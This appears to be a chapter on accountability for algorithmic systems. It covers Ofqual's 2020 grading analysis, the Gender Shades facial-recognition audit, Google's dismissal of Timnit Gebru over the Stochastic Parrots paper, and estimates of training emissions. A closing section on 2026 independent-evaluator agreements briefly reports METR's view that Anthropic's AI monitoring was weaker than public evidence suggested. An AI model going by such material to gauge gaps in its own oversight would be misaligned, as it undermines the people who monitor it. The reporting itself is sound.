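In its equality analysis, Ofqual found no evidence that the process had introduced bias. It compared students from different backgrounds who had similar GCSE results, and checked whether the gaps between them had changed since 2018 and 2019. Students eligible for free school meals were 0.04 of a grade behind otherwise similar students in 2019 and 0.08 behind in 2020, a change below Ofqual's threshold for practical importance. The gap between students of high and low socio-economic status narrowed from 0.10 to 0.04.

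This is good evidence that poorer students as a group did not fall much further behind. It doesn't show that the existing gaps were fair, or that an exceptional student at a school with weak past results got the right grade. It also compared students by background, not type of school, so it is consistent with the larger gains at private schools.

In *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence* (2021), the Office for Statistics Regulation reviewed the models used in all four UK nations and agreed that attainment gaps had not widened. But it identified the belief that poorer students had lost out as a key cause of public anger. It found that the exam regulators had sought too little outside statistical criticism, had not fully explained the models' limits and had checked few individual results before releasing them. It also worried that the episode would deter public bodies from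 using statistical models at all.

### The Gender Shades audit

With facial recognition, software that matches a face in an image to a known person, the evidence of unequal treatment was more direct. The best-known study was *Gender Shades*, a bias audit published in February 2018 by Joy Buolamwini of the MIT Media Lab and Timnit Gebru, then at Microsoft Research and later at Google. They collected photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries and labelled each by skin tone and gender. They then ran the photographs through software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that classified each face as male or female. The error rates were:

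| | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

A single accuracy figure would have hidden most of this. Microsoft's software was wrong on only 6.3% of all the faces.

The audit tested how well software classified faces by gender, which is a different task from matching a face to a suspect, so it could not show how often police software would identify the wrong person. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested face matching in a study published in December 2019. Many programs wrongly matched photographs of two different people 10 to 100 times as often when the people were Asian or African American as when they were white, though some of the most accurate programs showed little difference.

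### Three companies pull back

On 25 May 2020 a Minneapolis police officer killed George Floyd, and protests against police racism spread across the United States. On 8 June IBM told Congress it no longer offered general-purpose facial recognition software to anyone, and gave no end date. Two days later Amazon barred police from using its Rekognition service for one year, with an exception for groups searching for trafficking victims and missing children. On 11 June Microsoft said it did not sell facial recognition to US police departments and would not do so until a national law governed its use.

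The protests best explain the timing. *Gender Shades* had been public for more than two years, and the companies had first responded by improving their software. In a follow-up audit in 2019, Raji and Buolamwini found that Microsoft's error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen to about 1.5% and IBM's to 17%. They also tested Amazon's software, which was wrong about 31% of the time for the same group. Amazon disputed the method and kept selling to police. The audits had already linked facial recognition to race in the public's mind, which probably helps explain why companies under pressure over policing chose to give up this product. Microsoft also had little to lose, since by its own account it had no US police departments as customers.

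Wired predicted that IBM's exit would change little, because police bought from other companies, including NEC, Idemia, Thales and Clearview AI. The pauses lasted longer than a sceptic might have expected. Amazon extended its moratorium indefinitely in 2021, and by early 2026 Congress had still not passed the law that Microsoft was waiting for. But police kept using other suppliers, as Wired had predicted. Clearview's chief executive told the BBC in 2023 that US police had run nearly a million searches with its software. NEC supplies London's Metropolitan Police, whose live facial recognition cameras led to 962 arrests in the year to September 2025. In January 2026 the US Department of Homeland Security named NEC as the supplier of Mobile Fortify, a phone app that immigration officers use to identify people by their faces.

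IBM's withdrawal was also narrower than it sounded. In 2023 the company won a British government contract for a biometrics system that would include face matching for police. IBM said this was consistent with its 2020 commitment because the system was not general-purpose or meant for mass surveillance.

Rules for the police have had a more direct effect. In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, for a theft he had not committed, after software using algorithms from NEC and another supplier wrongly matched his driving licence photograph to a shoplifter. None of the three companies' pauses would have prevented that arrest. Under Williams's 2024 settlement, Detroit police may no longer arrest anyone based on a facial recognition match alone.

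## Documents and testimony: Google's dismissal of Timnit Gebru

Timnit Gebru, who co-wrote the *Gender Shades* audit, joined Google in September 2018. She and Margaret Mitchell (not Melanie Mitchell, whom Wired quoted on GPT-3) led a team of about a dozen people studying the social effects of AI. On 2 December 2020 Gebru tweeted that Google had fired her, but Google said she had resigned.

Wired reported on the dispute that month and published a long investigation in June 2021, *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* by Simonite (2021). Much of it relies on Gebru's recollections and on Google employees who declined to be named. Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* includes the full text of two of the main emails, one that Gebru sent to a staff list and one in which Jeff Dean, Google's head of research, explained her departure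 to employees.

### From approval to dismissal

In September 2020 Gebru asked the linguist Emily Bender whether she had written about the ethics of large language models. Bender had not, so they began a paper with one of Bender's students and four of Gebru's colleagues, including Mitchell. Google requires an internal review of its researchers' papers before they may publish. According to Vice, Gebru submitted the draft for review on 7 October and Google approved it the next day. Dean wrote to her about the paper that month, saying he "would definitely learn from reading it".

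Most of what is known about the events of November comes from Gebru. She says that about a week before Thanksgiving her manager's manager, Megan Kacholia, called her to a video meeting at a few hours' notice. Kacholia told her to retract the paper or remove the Google authors' names by 27 November, and was vague about the objections. On Thanksgiving Day Gebru's manager, Samy Bengio, read her a list of criticisms that Kacholia had told him not to send. Going by Gebru's recollection and her notes from the time, the criticisms included that the paper was too bleak and treated some topics casually. Gebru sent back six pages, asking how she might revise the paper. In his email, Dean confirms that he and Kacholia rejected the paper after it had been approved, but describes this as the regular process.

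On 1 December Gebru sent two emails. In the first, to Kacholia, she offered to take her name off the paper if Google told her who had reviewed it and how, and made future reviews more transparent. Otherwise she would leave once she had time to prepare her team. Platformer did not publish this email. In Dean's summary the demands sound broader and include the name of everyone consulted, but he too wrote that she had proposed to "work on an end date".

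The second email went to a list for women at Google Brain, the company's main AI lab. Gebru told them to stop writing documents about diversity because nobody held leaders accountable for the results. She wrote that women made up about 14% of the organisation's hires that year, and that Bengio had hired 39% women but had no incentive to do so. She also described the order to retract her paper and accused Google of "silencing marginalized voices".

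Kacholia replied the next day, rejecting the conditions and ending Gebru's employment at once. "The end of your employment should happen faster than your email reflects," she wrote. Her reason, as quoted in Columbia Journalism Review, was that parts of the staff-list email were "inconsistent with the expectations of a Google manager".

Google says Gebru resigned, because she had said she would leave if it refused her conditions, and it refused them. Gebru says she was fired, because she had offered to negotiate a leaving date and Google chose one for her. Vice reported that under California law, an employer who immediately dismisses a worker who has given notice has fired that worker. As Vice describes it, the rule applies to people who have named a leaving date, which Gebru had not. But although Gebru had told Google she was prepared to leave, Google dismissed her. Kacholia's email is hard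 to square with a resignation because it gave Gebru's conduct as a reason, and an employer needs no reason to accept a resignation.

### What the paper argued

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) was published in March 2021 with four of its original seven authors listed. Mitchell appears as "Shmargaret Shmitchell" of "The Aether", apparently a joke about the anonymous criticism from inside Google. The paper reviews earlier research and discusses whether language models have become too big. It contains no new experiments.

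"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" begins with the energy used to train large models. Training produces emissions, and the people whom climate change harms first seldom benefit from the models. The paper raises the question of whether it is fair for people in the Maldives to bear the environmental harm of ever larger English models when nobody builds similar ones for Dhivehi, their language.

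The next argument is that training data taken from the web, however large, overrepresents the people who write most online. OpenAI gathered GPT-2's training data by following links from Reddit, and in a 2016 survey 67% of Reddit's American users were men. Filtering can make this worse. The developers of one widely used collection removed every page containing any of about 400 "bad" words, most of them related to sex, and so probably lost many pages by and for gay and transgender people. Bender and colleagues recommend that developers collect only as much text as they can afford to document. Leading developers have since trained on far more text and disclosed less about it.

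The paper's title comes from its third argument. Bender and colleagues say that a language model strings words together "without any reference to meaning: a stochastic parrot". Stochastic means governed by probability. People automatically look for a speaker's intention behind fluent language, so they will find meaning in text even when nobody meant anything by it. To illustrate the danger, the paper cites the case of a Palestinian man whom Israeli police arrested after Facebook's software translated his "good morning" as "attack them".

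The paper's most debatable claim is that models understand nothing. Bender and colleagues argue that a model can't learn meaning because its training data contain only the form of language. That follows only if form carries too little information about the world to reconstruct any of it. The Othello network, which learned the state of a board from lists of moves, suggests that this is sometimes false. The paper's warning about readers doesn't depend on this claim, because a fluent mistranslation can mislead the police whether or not the software understands Arabic.

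### Dean's objections

Dean told employees that the paper ignored too much relevant research. He said it discussed the environmental impact of large models but disregarded later work on making them more efficient, and raised the problem of bias without considering recent work on reducing it. He also complained that the authors had shared the paper a day before the conference deadline, although Google required two weeks for review.

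MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) describes the draft, which Bender had supplied. The draft had 128 references and did mention work on both problems, but argued that this work had not gone far enough. Bender said she was open to adding more references. Nicolas Le Roux, a Google researcher in Montreal, wrote that reviewers had always checked his papers for sensitive material, "never for the quality of the literature review". Vice cites figures from a group of Google employees showing that 41% of internal reviews happened after the deadline.

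The conference accepted the paper nine days after the dismissal, according to Science for the People's *Stochastic Parrots*. Its reviewers evidently thought the paper was good enough to publish, though that doesn't prove every section was balanced. Dean may have had a point about the section on energy. But the usual remedy for missing citations is to add them, and Gebru had asked how to revise. The complaint about lateness is even weaker, because Dean acknowledged in his email that the paper had been approved.

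### Does training a model use as much energy as a car?

In covering the paper, Wired repeated the claim that training a language model can use as much energy as a car does over its lifetime. The comparison comes from *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum, 2019), which compared carbon dioxide emissions. It estimated that an average car emits 126,000 pounds over its lifetime, including fuel. Its highest estimate for a language model was 626,155 pounds (284 tonnes), about as much as five cars.

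The 284 tonnes was an estimate of the emissions from a neural architecture search, in which software tries many designs to find a better one, not from training a single model. Training Google's BERT model once produced an estimated 1,438 pounds, about 1% of a car's lifetime emissions.

Strubell and colleagues estimated the search's emissions without running it. They knew from a Google paper that it had taken 979 million training steps, and they assumed that every 300,000 steps took as long as training a full-sized model, 84 hours on eight processors. That makes 274,120 hours. At about 1.5 kilowatts, plus 58% for cooling and other overheads, the search would have used 656,347 kilowatt-hours. They multiplied this by the American average of 0.954 pounds of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour.

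Two years later, *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2021), which Dean co-authored, corrected the estimate using Google's own records. The search had tested its designs on a small substitute task, so each step took much less computation than Strubell and colleagues had assumed. Their energy estimate was 18.7 times too high for an average organisation, and their emissions estimate was 88 times too high for Google's efficient data centre. The search emitted 3.2 tonnes, about one-eighteenth of a car's lifetime total. Patterson and colleagues added that the press had mistaken the emissions from a search for those from training a single model, although developers can reuse a search's result many times.

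The same paper estimates that training GPT-3 used 1,287 megawatt-hours and emitted 552 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, nearly as much as ten cars emit in their lifetimes. Although Wired's comparison had a faulty source, it was too low for GPT-3, the most famous language model of 2020.

The correction only partly vindicates Dean. It came out in April 2021, so Gebru's draft could not have cited it. Strubell and colleagues had made their error because Google's original paper did not report the search's energy use. Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2022), in *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink*, found that such outside estimates had been off by factors of 100 to 100,000, and urged researchers to publish their emissions. The published "Stochastic Parrots" paper does not mention a car, but it wrongly says that Strubell and colleagues had themselves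 trained the model whose emissions they had estimated at 284 tonnes.

Training also accounts for only part of a model's energy use. Patterson and colleagues cite industry estimates that 80–90% of machine-learning computing goes into using models after training. In August 2025 Google reported that the median text prompt to its Gemini app used 0.24 watt-hours. At that rate, the energy used to train GPT-3 would be enough to answer about 5.4 billion prompts. The median for text prompts is of little use for estimating the energy used by a long programming job, which can involve many steps.

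### Why did Google act?

Wired judged the paper unremarkable. Mitchell had expected readers to find it boring, and an academic who saw it called it "middle of the road". But a company selling a product may not welcome a summary of its problems, even if academics already know them, so Google's reaction was less strange than it looks. The paper mentioned BERT, which helped run Google's search engine, more than a dozen times.

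Google may have had different reasons for blocking the paper in November and dismissing Gebru in December. Commercial sensitivity best explains the decision to block the paper. An employee familiar with internal review told Simonite that resistance grew as research came closer to search and advertising. The criticisms that Bengio read out also included a defense of Google's products, on the grounds that all its uses of language models were "engineered to avoid" the pitfalls in the paper. But Dean had encouraged Gebru to think about those pitfalls, and another senior executive had asked to see the draft.

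Gebru's email attacking the diversity programmes helps explain why Google dismissed her so quickly, since Kacholia cited it as a reason. It cannot explain the November order, which came before it. Google's leaders may also have had little patience left, because Gebru had challenged them about the company's treatment of women since her first months there.

Some colleagues suspected a rivalry between teams, in which groups closer to Google's products thought Gebru was intruding on their territory. In September 2020, 40 Google employees met to discuss the future of language models. Two other teams working on responsible AI attended, but nobody invited Gebru's. Wired presented the rivalry as conjecture, and the lack of an invitation is weak evidence for it.

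Others blamed her conduct. One Google researcher told Simonite that her behaviour was "very far outside the norm" and recalled a heated argument on a mailing list in mid-2020. The argument began after Gebru posted a warning that text generators could produce racist and sexist language, and colleagues carried on the discussion without mentioning it. Google said that managers had withheld details of their feedback partly because they feared she would spread it around the company. Gebru blamed racism and sexism as well as censorship. In an interview with MIT Technology Review (2020), she said that when she was due to become a manager, people objected that she seemed unhappy at Google, without asking why. Her critics and supporters often describe the same incidents, so more testimony of this kind is unlikely to settle the matter. Wired could not establish who had decided to block the paper.

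### After the dismissal

More than 2,000 Google employees and 2,600 outsiders had signed a protest letter by mid-December. Mitchell, who believed discrimination had played a part, wrote a program to search her work email for notes she had kept about incidents at Google. Google suspended her in January 2021 and fired her on 19 February, saying she had taken confidential documents out of the company. Her lawyers said the company had fired her for raising concerns about race and gender. Bengio left Google for Apple.

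Dean apologised for how he had handled Gebru's exit, and Google said it would start grading executives on diversity goals, NDTV reported. These steps partly met the demand for accountability that Gebru had made in her email to a staff list. But a Google source told Simonite that new research rules would require more input from lawyers and product teams on papers about sensitive or commercial topics.

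Nicholas Carlini, another Google researcher, had already complained about such input in a long internal email. He wrote that company lawyers had edited a different paper on language models after Gebru's dismissal. By his account, they played down the problems it reported and removed references to Google's own technology. He compared their intervention to "Big Brother stepping in". His complaint concerns a different author and a different paper, which makes it harder to attribute the whole affair to Gebru's personality.

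The conference that had accepted the paper dropped Google as a sponsor. Luke Stark, a researcher at the University of Western Ontario, turned down a $60,000 grant from the company. A WIRED opinion essay, *Timnit Gebru’s Exit From Google Exposes a Crisis in AI* (2020), concluded that corporate-funded research "can never be divorced from the realities of power". Gebru's career is a partial counterexample. While working at Microsoft, she published *Gender Shades*, which criticised the company's software, and her lab promoted press coverage of the paper. Microsoft kept its research division fairly separate from its products, which may be why she met little resistance.

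Gebru founded the Distributed AI Research Institute in December 2021, a year after leaving Google, with money from charitable foundations. She has since extended her criticism from large models to the goal of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do almost any intellectual task. In *The TESCREAL bundle* (2024), she and the philosopher Émile Torres traced that goal to ideologies with roots in eugenics. They also argued that engineers cannot properly test a system with no defined purpose, and should build systems for specific tasks instead. The second argument is stronger because it doesn't depend on where the goal came from.

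### Who can block publication in 2026

The AI researcher Deborah Raji told Wired in 2021 that "true accountability needs to come from the outside". In late 2026 two leading companies gave outsiders more access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that staff from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, would get access similar to an employee's and that METR would publish its risk assessments. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic cannot veto the reports, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) noted that it can require METR to remove certain sensitive findings.

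In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations. They too publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

These powers are much narrower than Google's in 2020, when managers could order a whole paper withdrawn on the advice of people they would not name. Anthropic also cannot fire METR's employees. But removing passages can still hide a lot. In an October 2026 review of one of Anthropic's risk reports, METR wrote that examples withheld from the public version had led it to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers of the public version could not judge those examples for themselves.

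Neither agreement would have protected Gebru, who was an employee publishing her own research. In April 2021, several founding editors of a new journal of AI ethics called for researchers in industry to disclose who had vetted their papers and how. Gebru had asked Kacholia for similar information.
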